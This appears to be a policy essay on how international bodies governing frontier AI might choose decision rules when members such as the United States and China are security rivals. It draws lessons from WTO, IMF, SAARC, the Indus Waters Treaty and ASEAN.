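# Decision rules for international AI bodies whose members are security rivals

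## Decision rules, security rivals and the AI bodies that exist

An international organization needs a decision rule. This is a provision, usually in its founding treaty, that sets how much agreement among member states a decision requires. Any one of the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can block a decision, while a bare majority in the United Nations General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of the rest. Governments developed these rules for trade, money, health and war, and any international body on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has to choose from them or invent a new one.

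Choosing a decision rule is hardest when the members are security rivals, meaning states that plan for armed conflict or coercion against each other and so weigh what a rival gains from any joint decision. For frontier AI, the most important rivals are the United States and China. A body that includes both has to give each a reason to join, and each will want to know what the other could push through against its will. The body also has to be able to make decisions once both have joined. Giving each government a veto would give both a reason to join, but could easily leave the body unable to decide anything.

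### What a decision rule settles

Organizations use a few main decision rules and combine them freely. Most of the examples in the table come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review. The WTO's definition of consensus is as quoted in Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (2025).

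| Rule | A decision passes when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | more than half of the votes are in favour | ordinary resolutions of the UN General Assembly |
| Qualified majority | a set share above one half, such as two thirds, is in favour | the World Health Organization's choice of a Director-General |
| Unanimity | every member votes in favour | changes to the World Bank's rules on withdrawal |
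| Consensus | no member formally objects; no vote takes place | most WTO decisions |
| Weighted voting | the required share of votes is in favour, and members hold unequal numbers of votes under a criterion such as contribution or use | the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where votes largely follow the size of a member's economy |
| Veto | the votes reach the threshold and no holder of a veto refuses | the UN Security Council, with its five permanent members |
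| Chamber voting | the members sit in groups, and the decision also satisfies a condition in each group | the Council of the International Seabed Authority, which needs two thirds overall and at least a tie in each of four chambers |
| Flexible participation | some members go ahead with a measure and the others stay out without blocking it | WTO side agreements that bind only their signatories |

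People arguing about these rules often conflate how votes are distributed, how many votes a decision needs, and whether the decision is binding. In the General Assembly, each state has one vote, a majority is normally enough, and resolutions are not binding. According to Forethought, powerful states expected the majority to outvote them, so they made sure the resolutions would have no legal force. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but its voting rule is much stricter. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against it.

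Each member of the Security Council also has one vote, but only the permanent members have a veto. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, discuss the Council under weighted voting because they care more about unequal power than about the number of votes. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a designer has to distinguish the number of votes from the power to block, since a state may accept equal votes if it also gets a veto. Founders can also limit what a decision rule applies to with a scope exclusion, a founding clause that keeps named subjects, such as military or bilateral matters, off a body's agenda.

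Consensus differs from unanimity in how it treats silence. Under the WTO's definition of consensus, a member that is present and says nothing has allowed the decision to pass. This could matter between rivals, because a government that would never vote publicly for the other side's proposal may still be willing to stay silent. Not every body treats silence this way. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton, 2010) describes a General Assembly resolution on a report from the UN's nuclear agency that received 146 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions. The Assembly held a vote despite the lack of opposition because five governments wanted their reluctance on the record.

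What happens when consensus fails also matters a great deal. At the UN conference that negotiated the law of the sea, delegates had agreed not to vote until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Payton notes that they therefore had to decide every matter of substance twice, first on whether those efforts had failed, which took a two-thirds vote, and then on the text. In the IMF the chair takes the "sense of the meeting" instead of a vote, but everyone present knows the voting weights, and a position carries when the directors behind it have enough votes to win. Payton calls this bargaining in the shadow of the vote. She argues that the states pushing for consensus will be those that expect to lose under the formal rule, whether or not they are major powers. The WTO treaty also allows a vote, but according to Van den Bossche the members have very rarely held one in thirty years. So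 "consensus" in the IMF is close to an uncounted weighted vote, while in the WTO it is close to a veto for every member.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014) explain why a state would accept less than a veto by describing a trade-off between two costs. Decision costs are the time, concessions and lost agreements involved in reaching a decision. Exploitation costs are the harm a member suffers when the others outvote it. As the required share of votes goes up, decision costs rise because more states must agree, and exploitation costs fall because fewer states can be outvoted. Unanimity would be best for everyone if decision costs were zero, and a simple majority would be enough if exploitation costs were zero. The best threshold for a real organization is the one that minimizes the sum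 of the two.

Posner and Sykes predict lower voting thresholds where the members are alike, since a member that loses a vote among like-minded states loses little. Security rivals are much less alike, so a lost vote could do them more harm. Majority rule is tolerable elsewhere partly because a state that loses today expects to win some later vote, and the wins and losses roughly even out. Other votes might not offset one that gave inspectors access to a rival's most sensitive computing sites, or gave the rival access to a state's own.

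States do bargain over the voting threshold when they join. Blake and Payton recount the founding of the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produce aluminium ore. Australia was the only developed country among the founders and feared it would always be outvoted. The others agreed to unanimity voting so that it would join.

The difficulty of enforcing decisions also favors unanimity. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* starts from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision. A voting system therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to comply even after losing a vote. Their model partly explains why unanimity is so widespread, and it shows that majority rule is easier to sustain where members tend to want the same things. If the majority in an AI body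 adopted a decision that the United States or China rejected, the decision would depend on that government's willingness to comply anyway, and it is hard to see why it would do so in a dispute.

The case for unanimity is therefore strong, at least for decisions that restrict what a great power may do. But members bound by it agree on little. Blake and Payton connect the rule with gridlock and with shallow agreements limited to what the most reluctant member can accept. They also note that once a commitment exists, a member that likes it can veto any revision, even after circumstances have changed. They expect this to be uncommon, partly because many commitments have expiry or renewal dates. A body on frontier AI would do well to set such dates too, since a technical standard that members can amend only unanimously could be out of date within a year.

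Posner and Sykes think that every existing system is unsatisfactory, and they blame this more on an intellectual failure than on great-power politics, since nobody has designed a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought, so that a state can register how strongly it cares. They concede that it may be too unusual to be adopted any time soon. Their diagnosis seems to fit trading partners better than security rivals, because a better voting rule does not remove the conflict when one member partly wants another to lose.

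### The arithmetic of unanimity

A small calculation shows how fast decision costs can grow. Suppose that each member accepts a given proposal with probability 0.95, and that the members make up their minds independently. The chance that all *n* of them accept is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all accept) = 0.95ⁿ

If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and all must accept it, a body of 8 members would pass it 66% of the time. That falls to 14% with 38 members and about 0.02% with the WTO's 166. For a body of 166 to have even odds of agreeing, each member would need about a 99.6% chance of accepting. Under a two-thirds rule, the 8-member body would pass the proposal more than 99% of the time.

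The OECD, the organization of mostly rich economies, has 38 members, and Forethought lists it among the bodies that decide by unanimity. Forethought reports that it can move quickly on policy because its members mostly want the same things, although the formula implies that it should hardly function. The formula goes wrong there because it assumes that members decide independently. If all members share the same doubts, they refuse the same proposals, and the chance of unanimity can be as high as 95% whatever the size of the body. If no two members ever refuse the same proposal, 8 members agree only 60% of the time (1 minus 8 times 0.05). With 20 or more members, the chance of unanimity can drop to zero. Members also redraft a text until the last objector accepts it, so even when they agree often, the texts they adopt may be much weaker than the original proposals.

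Among rivals, independence fails in ways that make agreement harder. One government's support for a proposal may itself be the other's reason to refuse. A crisis also makes a member less willing to agree to anything, even on unrelated matters. If one of eight members' probability of agreeing drops from 0.95 to 0.10 while the others stay at 0.95, the chance of unanimity falls from 66% to 7%. The refusals also persist from one proposal to the next. If all eight members decided independently, each with a 0.95 probability of agreeing, the chance that ten proposals in a row would fail is roughly one in 50,000, but all ten should be expected to fail when a standing dispute leads one member to refuse everything.

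The WTO's record looks much more like the standing dispute, even though its quarrels were mostly over trade. Van den Bossche reports that in April 2025 Colombia, speaking for 130 members, proposed for the 86th time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal. The United States blocked the proposal, as it had every time before. On another occasion it refused to adopt a meeting's agenda, which kept Venezuela's request for a panel on American trade restrictions from coming up. A member that can block the agenda can stop a discussion as well as a decision, so the rule for procedural questions needs as much care as the rule for substantive ones.

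Flexible participation is the obvious way to avoid a veto, but it works only if the founding text lets a group opt in without the other members' consent. By February 2024, 126 WTO members had finished an agreement to make cross-border investment easier, which would have bound only those that joined. Placing it within WTO law still required a consensus of the whole membership. India refused because it objected to negotiations that not every member had approved and wanted older issues dealt with first. South Africa and Türkiye later refused as well.

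Van den Bossche calls this an abuse of consensus but does not want to give up consensus itself. In his view, consensus decisions have more legitimacy and states are more likely to comply with them. Many of the poorer members go further. In 2024 the African group and its allies from the Caribbean and Pacific called the principle non-negotiable, since it protects the smallest members from the largest. They were suspicious of a proposal for "responsible consensus", under which members would use the power to block with restraint, and nobody had said who would judge what was responsible. Security rivals would have even less reason to trust each other's restraint.

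### When a share of the votes becomes a veto

A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision alone. The rules may grant it by name, as in the Security Council, or it may follow from arithmetic. Suppose that a decision needs *q* percent of all votes and that one member holds *s* percent. If that member refuses, the others can assemble at most 100 − *s*. The proposal fails whenever this is less than *q*, so the member can block alone when

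*s* > 100 − *q*

The IMF requires 85% of the votes to amend its founding articles or to change its quotas, on which members' votes depend. A member with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block these decisions, and the United States is the only one, as Forethought notes. Investment decisions need only 70%, so blocking them takes more than 30%, and the United States cannot do so alone. Founders can thus give a state a veto over some decisions but not others just by setting different thresholds.

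Redistributing votes also requires an 85% majority, so the state with the veto can keep it. Forethought judges that China and Europe have too few votes in the Fund and the United States too many, and reports that this requirement is currently holding up a change. This is an awkward precedent for a joint AI body, because relative positions in AI can shift much faster than relative sizes of economies, and a weighting that looks fair at the founding may be hard to correct later.

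Groups of members can block decisions by the same arithmetic. High-income countries hold 70% of the votes in the IMF, according to *The global democratic deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026). The remaining countries, with about 30%, could block an amendment if they all refused to support it, but for a decision that requires 70%, their share is right around what they would need to block it. Some founders have written rules to stop a few large members from blocking this way. In the Council of the European Union, an ordinary decision needs the support of states with 65% of the population. On its own, that rule would let the three largest states block any such decision, so the treaty requires at least four states to vote against a proposal before it fails on population.

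### What founders have chosen, and how it has worked

Blake and Payton collected the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organizations created between 1944 and 2005. Forethought rounds the shares to 45% for majority voting, 35% for unanimity and 20% for weighted votes. The rules varied greatly with the type of work. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an international security organization was 48 percentage points more likely to have unanimity than an otherwise similar organization. Weighted votes were 76 points more likely in a development bank or fund and 30 points more likely in an organization for a single commodity. A major power among the founders raised the chance of weighted votes by only 8 points.

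Organizations with more founding members were less likely to adopt unanimity. For an organization with none of those features, the model gives about a 50% chance of unanimity with five founding members, 25% with fifteen and almost no chance above forty, where majority voting predominates.

In an AI body that included the United States and China, security concerns would favor unanimity, the need for two indispensable members would favor weighted votes, and near-universal membership, if it had it, would favor majority rule. The data don't show which of these would prevail. They also record only one rule per organization, the one for ordinary policy decisions in its highest body, so they leave out technical committees, where the rule may be quite different. Gould (2016), who studies the growing prevalence of consensus, points out that the data don't record consensus as a separate rule either.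 Some of the bodies classified as majority bodies, probably including the WTO, hardly ever vote.

History gives some reason to expect a different rule for technical work. The technical unions that states set up in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were among the first to drop unanimity, according to older legal scholarship summarised by Forethought. Their remit was narrow, so governments had less to lose if a vote went against them, and the experts who staffed them accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. It is doubtful that work on frontier AI could ever be that narrow, because the results of testing what a model can do may also be information about a weapon.

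There is less evidence on how well the rules work than on how common they are. In a 2022 survey that Forethought also summarises, Panke, Polat and Hohlstein asked around 1,000 delegates from about fifty organizations to rate their own organizations. Delegates rated organizations with consensus rules lower at solving problems, and those with an autonomous secretariat higher. These ratings are perceptions, and the comparison has a selection problem. If founders pick stricter rules where members trust each other least, those organizations would score badly under any rule. The survey is a reason to be wary of consensus as a default for an AI body, but it does not show that dropping consensus would have made the lower-rated organizations work.

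In late 2026, the bodies that face these choices on AI are the United Nations panel and dialogue, a Chinese-led organization, the network of national AI safety institutes, and the dialogue between the United States and China. Each raises the questions of which decision rule suits which task and whether technical work can continue during a security dispute between members. The alternative is security linkage, in which the dispute changes the technical work or a government uses that work as leverage.

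## South Asia: unanimity in SAARC and the Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947, and both have nuclear weapons. They have also tried to cooperate under two very different sets of rules. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC), founded in 1985, requires its eight member governments to decide everything unanimously. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 leaves far less to decide because it fixes how the two countries share six rivers. It also lets either country take a dispute to outsiders without the other's consent. SAARC's leaders have not met since 2014. The treaty survived decades of hostility, but India stopped observing much of it in April 2025. Some of its procedures continue without India.

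### SAARC's charter

SAARC's members are Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, the Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Under Article X of its charter, "Decisions at all levels shall be taken on the basis of unanimity." The rule covers technical committees as well as leaders' summits. Unlike the nineteenth-century technical unions, SAARC requires unanimity even for expert work, so a government with a grievance can block a crop research project as easily as a summit declaration.

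The second clause is a scope exclusion: "Bilateral and contentious issues shall be excluded from the deliberations." It keeps Kashmir off the agenda, along with India's quarrels with its smaller neighbours. The Arctic Council's exclusion is narrower, covering only military security. SAARC's clause is vaguer, because the charter does not define "contentious". If one member calls a transport link contentious, the others cannot overrule it, since doing so would also require unanimity.

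Article VII of the *Charter of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation* also covers projects that involve more than two members but not all of them. The standing committee, made up of the top officials of the members' foreign ministries, may set up action committees for these projects. But it must decide unanimously, so a state that doesn't want to take part in a project can still stop the others from running it within SAARC. The WTO's investment agreement faced the same problem. The charter of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, goes further in letting some members proceed without the rest.

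### Trucks and a satellite

At the Kathmandu summit in November 2014, the members had two transport agreements ready to sign, which would have let road vehicles and trains from one member state carry passengers and goods into another. Pakistan declined to sign, saying it had not completed its internal procedures, and its refusal alone blocked both. In June 2015, Bangladesh, Bhutan, India and Nepal signed a motor vehicles agreement outside SAARC.

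The smaller group had trouble too, so Pakistan's refusal was not the only thing holding back road transport in the region. The upper house of Bhutan's parliament rejected the agreement in 2016, amid worries about traffic and pollution, and Bhutan later told the other three to go ahead without it. The three then spent years on the protocols that would put the agreement into effect.

In 2014, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a satellite to serve all the SAARC countries. Pakistan wanted to develop it jointly, while India preferred to build and pay for it alone. Pakistan left the project, and India launched the satellite for the remaining members in May 2017 as the South Asia Satellite. The unanimity rule hardly mattered, because India paid for everything and needed nothing from SAARC. The neighbours received a service from one government, with no joint body in charge of it.

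Both projects could go ahead because Pakistan was not essential to them. A truck can drive from Kolkata to Dhaka or Kathmandu without crossing Pakistan, though the direct route from India to Afghanistan runs through it. An AI body would find it harder to work around a holdout, because a testing standard that either the United States or China ignored would not cover many of the most capable models.

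### An absence that works as a veto

In September 2016, militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri in Kashmir, less than two months before Pakistan was due to host the next SAARC summit in Islamabad. India blamed Pakistan and refused to attend. Raj reports in *India blames Pakistan for SAARC stagnation amid Maldives push* (2026) that Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Bhutan also stayed away. The Indian opposition politician Manish Tewari, in *Kathmandu, Islamabad and a Decade of Silence*, counts four governments that followed India within days. Pakistan postponed the summit and promised new dates, but never set any.

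According to Tewari, SAARC's foreign ministers last met formally in March 2016. They continued to meet informally at the UN General Assembly until 2021, when those meetings stopped over the question of who should represent Afghanistan after the Taliban took Kabul. Nepal has held the chair since 2014.

The SAARC charter probably does not give any member the right to stop a summit. *Killing Saarc*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, distinguishes the annual summit, which the charter makes mandatory, from special sessions, which need the members' agreement. The charter also excludes bilateral disputes from discussion, and on this reading a government that refuses to attend until the other side settles such a dispute defeats the purpose of that rule. The argument seems sound, but it has had no effect, because in practice a summit does not take place if one member opts out. The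 exclusion limits what delegates may discuss at a summit but does not stop a government from staying away over an excluded subject.

A founding text can allow a body to meet without all its members by setting a quorum, the minimum number that must be present. With a quorum of six, SAARC could have met without India and one other member. If Tewari's count is right, only three of the eight members were still willing to attend the 2016 summit, so that quorum would not have saved it. Afghanistan and Bangladesh had their own quarrels with Pakistan at the time.

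Several of the smaller members want to revive SAARC. The Maldives' president, Mohamed Muizzu, offered to mediate in July 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Maldives ready to help revive SAARC* (2026). In October he went to Islamabad and called for a summit as soon as possible, The Kathmandu Post's *Members push to revive SAARC, but India holds firm* (2026) reports. Bangladesh's new government has also made revival a foreign policy objective. India has not changed its position. Its foreign ministry's spokesman answered the July appeal by saying that everyone in South Asia knows which country is "stymying SAARC", according to Bhuyan's *SAARC's Revival Dilemma* (2026).

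### What continued without summits

Parts of SAARC kept operating after 2016. Tewari notes that committees of mid-ranking officials still meet and that members pay their dues, and Raj describes technical exchanges as intermittent. The SAARC Development Fund, based in Bhutan, kept financing projects, and the South Asian University in New Delhi kept teaching students from across the region. Specialist centres also stayed open, including those for agriculture in Dhaka, energy in Islamabad, and tuberculosis and HIV in Kathmandu.

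These bodies already had premises, staff and a host government, so they could carry on with few new decisions from above. New work is harder because the standing committee has to approve projects and their financing, and any member can refuse. The technical committees and regional centres report upward through a chain of officials, according to NTI, a nonprofit that tracks weapons and security agreements.

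In responding to Covid-19, members got around the unanimity rule as they had with the satellite, by no longer acting jointly in any strong sense. In March 2020, Modi invited the other governments to a video conference and proposed an emergency fund, to which India pledged $10 million. Pakistan wanted SAARC's secretariat to administer the money. India preferred to let each government decide how to spend its own pledge, which made the fund more like a set of national aid programmes under a shared name. The fund did deliver medical supplies quickly.

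### A treaty that leaves little to decide

The rivers of the Indus system reach Pakistan through territory that India controls, and they supply about 80% of Pakistan's irrigated agriculture. India and Pakistan negotiated the Indus Waters Treaty over nine years with help from the World Bank, which also signed it. A World Bank fact sheet (2018) describes it as one of the most successful international treaties.

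*The Indus Waters Treaty* divides the rivers rather than the volume of water in them. India may use the three eastern rivers (the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi) without restriction. Pakistan gets the three western rivers (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab), but the treaty allows India a few uses of them, including household supply, some irrigation, and hydroelectric plants that meet set design limits. India may store water on the western rivers only as the annexes permit.

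The two governments therefore never have to agree on how much water each will get in a given year, so neither can veto an annual allocation. They do have to agree to change or end the treaty, because Article XII allows either step only through a new treaty that both ratify. That is a unanimity rule like SAARC's, but it has nearly the opposite effect, because disagreement about changing the treaty leaves the existing division of the rivers in force, while disagreement about a SAARC proposal means that nothing happens. The effect of a veto thus depends heavily on what happens when no decision is made.

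The drafters also tried to keep other disputes out of the treaty. India had to pay about £62 million, in ten annual instalments, towards canals and other works to replace the water Pakistan had been drawing from the eastern rivers, and it could not deduct any other financial claims against Pakistan. Article XI limits the agreement to the use of the rivers and bars either side from citing the treaty in support of any other claim. Both governments could therefore sign without conceding anything on Kashmir, through which several of the rivers flow.

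### From commission to court

The Permanent Indus Commission runs the treaty from day to day. It has one commissioner from each country, who should ordinarily be a senior engineer. The commissioners must meet at least once a year, and either can require a prompt inspection tour of works on the rivers. The governments must also exchange data every month on river flows, reservoir releases and canal withdrawals.

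With only two members, the commission cannot outvote anyone. The treaty instead provides for what happens when they fail to agree.

| Stage | How it starts | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | either country raises a point about the treaty or a possible breach | the two commissioners, by agreement |
| Difference | the commissioners fail to agree, and either one asks for an expert | a neutral expert, whose decision is binding |
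| Dispute | the matter falls outside the expert's list or the expert passes it on, and negotiation fails or stalls | a court of arbitration, by majority vote |

A refusal to agree therefore moves the matter to the next stage. Nor can a government block the final stage by dragging out negotiations. If one side concludes that the other is unduly delaying, it may ask for a court one month after inviting the other to negotiate. The World Bank's role is to appoint people to certain positions when one or both sides ask. The process can reach an outcome even if India or Pakistan dislikes it or objects to having one.

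The treaty's process for having outsiders settle disputes worked at least twice, both times at Pakistan's request, according to India's Ministry of Water Resources. A neutral expert ruled on India's Baglihar dam in 2007 after about a year and a half, and a seven-member court gave its final award on the Kishenganga plant in 2013 after about three years.

The procedure had a gap, though, which became apparent in 2016 during a dispute over the design of two Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishenganga and the larger Ratle. Pakistan asked for a court and India asked for a neutral expert. The treaty does not let the World Bank decide which request takes priority, so in December 2016 the Bank paused both to give the two governments time to settle on one. They had not done so when the Bank resumed both processes in March 2022. It made both appointments that October, which left two bodies considering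 overlapping questions. The law firm Aceris Law concludes that a treaty with both options should specify their order and which one prevails. The same applies to an AI agreement that lets a member refer a disputed test result to technical experts or to lawyers, because even when each side can start proceedings alone, starting different ones can cause years of delay.

### India's suspension and the rulings since

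The two countries observed the treaty through three wars and several smaller conflicts (Khaleej Times, *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says*, 2026). That changed after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on April 22, 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism. This was a clear case of security linkage, since India's condition for resuming the treaty had nothing to do with water. In May the two countries fought for four days.

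India stopped routine data exchanges and joint meetings and sped up work on hydroelectric plants, including Ratle. It still sent flood alerts during the monsoon on humanitarian grounds, according to The New Indian Express editorial *Update Indus Waters Treaty for a changed era*, which supports the suspension. India has found it much harder to withhold the water itself. It can use little more of the western rivers until it builds reservoirs, according to Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026). Pakistani officials still report unusual fluctuations in the flow, according to Arab News' *Pakistan won't allow water to be used as 'instrument of geopolitical pressure'* (2026), and Pakistan says it would treat any diversion as an act of war.

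The division of the rivers has largely held because India lacks the dams to change it, but the exchange of data ended as soon as India chose to stop sending it. Most of what governments propose to share on frontier AI, such as test results and incident reports, is much more like the data than the rivers, because a government can simply stop sending it.

India also tried to stop the neutral expert, French dam engineer Michel Lino, even though it had asked for an expert itself. It requested a pause in June 2025, according to The Week (2025). When India stayed away from the fourth meeting, Lino replied that he would decide without its further input if necessary, according to a summary of press reports by the exam-preparation company Vision IAS (2025). The Permanent Court of Arbitration's case page for *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* lists the case as pending,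 with a revised work programme from July 2026. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* therefore appears to be wrong in stating that the expert's work ended after the suspension.

The court of arbitration has also continued. It is a five-person panel for which the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague serves only as secretariat, although many news reports treat the two as one. India has never taken part. It regards the court as illegally constituted because, in its view, the treaty does not allow parallel proceedings on the same questions. The court rejected India's objections in 2023. In June 2025 it ruled that the suspension did not limit its competence, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* reports.

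Its rulings since then have been very detailed. In August 2025 the court held that India must generally "let flow" the western rivers and that the exceptions are narrow. An award of May 2026 dealt with pondage, the small amount of water that a plant may hold back to generate power at chosen times. The permitted amount depends partly on how much electricity the designers expect the plant to produce and when, so a government that wanted more storage could inflate its forecasts. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), the forecasts must be realistic and match how India will operate the plant. This is an engineering question, but it also affects how much control India has over the timing of Pakistan's water, so engineers are unlikely to be left to settle it without interference.

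On August 31, 2026, the court ruled unanimously that the treaty remains fully in force. It rejected every ground India had given publicly, including sovereignty, terrorism and climate change. According to Latif's *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (2026), it also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels at Ratle until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision, which is due in July 2027. The expert, by contrast, had considered a request for a pause in concreting to be beyond his power over procedure, according to a document from the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

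India replied that the court's pronouncements would not affect its projects, and nobody can make it comply. Because one side could start the procedure alone, it produced a legal answer that a joint decision never would have, but it did not bring India back to the commission. India was still defending the suspension in November 2026. By December the commission was dormant, according to Nepali Times' *India's climate diplomacy and its rivers*.

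India's complaint is partly about the treaty itself. India had repeatedly asked to renegotiate it before the Pahalgam attack, and its supporters argue that rules from 1960 do not suit melting glaciers, larger populations and the need to flush sediment from reservoirs. Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive* reports that the court found Pakistan had no duty to renegotiate, though the letters between the two governments suggested that Pakistan was willing to discuss changes. A treaty that one side can keep unchanged indefinitely is stable only while the other side prefers it to walking away. Fixed review dates might have relieved some of that pressure, although India would probably have suspended a review in 2025 along with the rest of the treaty.

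### Why SAARC stopped

Observers mostly blame SAARC's dormancy on the unanimity rule, the conflict between India and Pakistan, or India's size. The Kathmandu Post cites both the rule and the rivalry. India blames Pakistan's conduct, while *The SAARC question* (2026), an editorial in Pakistan's Express Tribune, attributes the dormancy almost entirely to India's foreign policy. Tewari mostly blames the combination of the rule and the rivalry, because giving every member a veto lets the angriest one block decisions.

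The unanimity rule cannot by itself explain why the number of SAARC summits dropped to zero after 2016, because the rule was the same before and after. SAARC held 18 summits in its first 29 years, although its charter promised at least one a year. Eleven of the 18 had been postponed, all before the Uri attack, and Tewari traces the postponements to a variety of causes, from Sri Lanka's anger about Indian troops on its soil to shortages of money and infrastructure in the Maldives and Bhutan. That variety gives some support to the view that the rule was the main cause, since refusals would then be expected from many members and over many subjects. But a majority rule would not obviously have helped in 2016, when most of the members stayed away.

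The conflict explains the timing better, but it had been just as bad before. In January 2002, the leaders of India and Pakistan both attended a SAARC summit in Kathmandu while their armies were massed along the border.

India has roughly three-quarters of SAARC's population and 75 to 80% of its output. Its neighbours fear domination, and India can find other partners when they become difficult. The Hindustan Times opinion article *SAARC empowers Delhi amidst global turmoil* describes a resulting dilemma, in which engaging more with the region brings India more resentment and withdrawing loses it influence. The article argues that abandoning SAARC did India little harm twelve years ago, when smaller groupings were multiplying and China was less active in South Asia, but would do more harm now. If so, the 2016 boycott may have lasted, unlike earlier interruptions, because India's alternatives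 had changed.

India's size also helps to explain the unanimity rule. If votes were proportional to population, India would hold about 75% of them and could pass any measure alone, even with a two-thirds threshold. If each state had one vote, six members with less than a quarter of the region's people could outvote India under the same threshold. Neither India nor its neighbours would be likely to accept the rule that favoured the other side, so unanimity was the easy choice. Requiring India's consent and a majority of the others might have been fairer, but it would have denied Pakistan a veto.

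BIMSTEC and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) are useful comparisons with SAARC. BIMSTEC, a group of countries around the Bay of Bengal, includes India and four other SAARC members but not Pakistan. The SCO includes India and Pakistan, along with China and Russia.

| Body | Decision rule | India and Pakistan both belong | India is by far the largest member | Leaders have met since 2016 |
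|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAARC | unanimity | yes | yes | no |
| BIMSTEC | consensus | no | yes | yes |
| SCO | consensus | yes | no | yes |

One member can block decisions in all three, so a strict rule is not enough to stop leaders from meeting. The conflict is not enough either, since Modi and Pakistan's prime minister both attended the SCO summit in China in 2025, less than four months after their countries had exchanged fire. In November 2026 a Pakistani minister came to New Delhi for an SCO forum, the first such invitation since the fighting, as ETV Bharat (2026) reported in Kannada. India presumably does not want to be absent from a body where Pakistan sits with China. If India stays away from SAARC, by contrast, the forum cannot meet and India loses little.

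Three organizations are too few to settle the matter, and holding meetings is weak evidence of cooperation. BIMSTEC's members agreed on a framework for a free trade area in 2004 and were still negotiating it two decades later, so regional cooperation has not been easy even without Pakistan. Most plausibly, the conflict caused the break in 2016, India's alternatives have prolonged it, and the unanimity rule has kept the other six members from continuing on their own.

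A record of every proposal that SAARC's committees rejected, and which member objected, would show whether refusals come mainly from India and Pakistan or from all eight members. An invitation to a summit in Malé or Kathmandu would test whether India objects only to meeting in Pakistan or to meeting Pakistan in SAARC at all. The most informative case would be a lasting improvement in relations between the two countries under the present charter. If summits then resumed but agreements still failed, their conflict would no longer adequately explain the failures.

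## Southeast Asia: consensus in ASEAN and agreements among fewer members

Thailand and Cambodia shelled each other across their border in July 2025 and again that December. Both belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), where any member can block a decision, much as under SAARC's unanimity rule. But ASEAN's leaders kept meeting, and between the two rounds of fighting they agreed to set up a regional AI safety network.

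### Consensus, and what happens without it

Article 20 of the 2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle for decisions. Officials usually settle objections in private before the ministers meet, so open refusals are rare.

If consensus fails, the heads of government at an ASEAN summit "may decide how a specific decision can be made". In principle they could choose to vote, but the charter gives the summit no voting rule, so they would presumably need consensus to adopt one. The government that blocked the original decision could block that as well. The summit also handles disputes between members that other procedures have failed to settle, and serious breaches of the charter. No clause takes away the say of a member accused of a breach. Under the Indus Waters Treaty, by contrast, either country can start proceedings before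 outsiders without the other's agreement.

Article 20 also lets specific agreements use other rules, and ASEAN's members have sometimes accepted weaker vetoes in such agreements. The commission that oversees their 1995 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. Under their 2004 protocol on trade disputes, a panel's ruling stands unless the members agree by consensus to reject it. Neither rule has been tested much. No country in the region has nuclear weapons, and the Philippines took its 2008 dispute with Thailand over cigarette taxes to the WTO instead.

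A lack of consensus can also hurt a member that wants to block a decision, as it did Myanmar's military government in October 2021. Its leader, who had seized power that February, expected to attend the ASEAN summit. The other governments said there was no consensus on having a political representative from Myanmar and invited a non-political one instead. Myanmar protested that this decision also lacked consensus. It lost because the others required everyone's agreement for a political representative to attend, and there was none. The restriction was still in place in November 2026, when ASEAN's secretary-general said the bloc might lift it gradually if Myanmar made progress on a peace plan, according to VietnamPlus' *49th ASEAN Summit highlights action-oriented regional cooperation* (2026).

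### ASEAN minus X

The charter also allows flexible participation under a formula known as "ASEAN minus X", where X is the number of members that stay out for the time being. Under Article 21, the formula applies only to implementing economic commitments, so all members must first agree on the commitment itself. They must then agree by consensus to use the formula. A member that dislikes a project can therefore stop the others from going ahead without it, as India did with the WTO's investment agreement.

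This catch matters less if the members give their permission early. A 1992 framework agreement on economic cooperation let two or more members proceed first if the rest were not ready. The formula suits a member that shares the goal but needs more time, such as a poorer country that wants to cut its tariffs later. It does little about a member that opposes the goal, which is more likely among security rivals.

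It is unclear whether a commitment on AI safety would qualify as economic. ASEAN's January 2026 reprint of the charter lists the digital ministers, who handle AI, under its economic community. A promise to share test results through them might therefore qualify, but a promise about military AI almost certainly would not.

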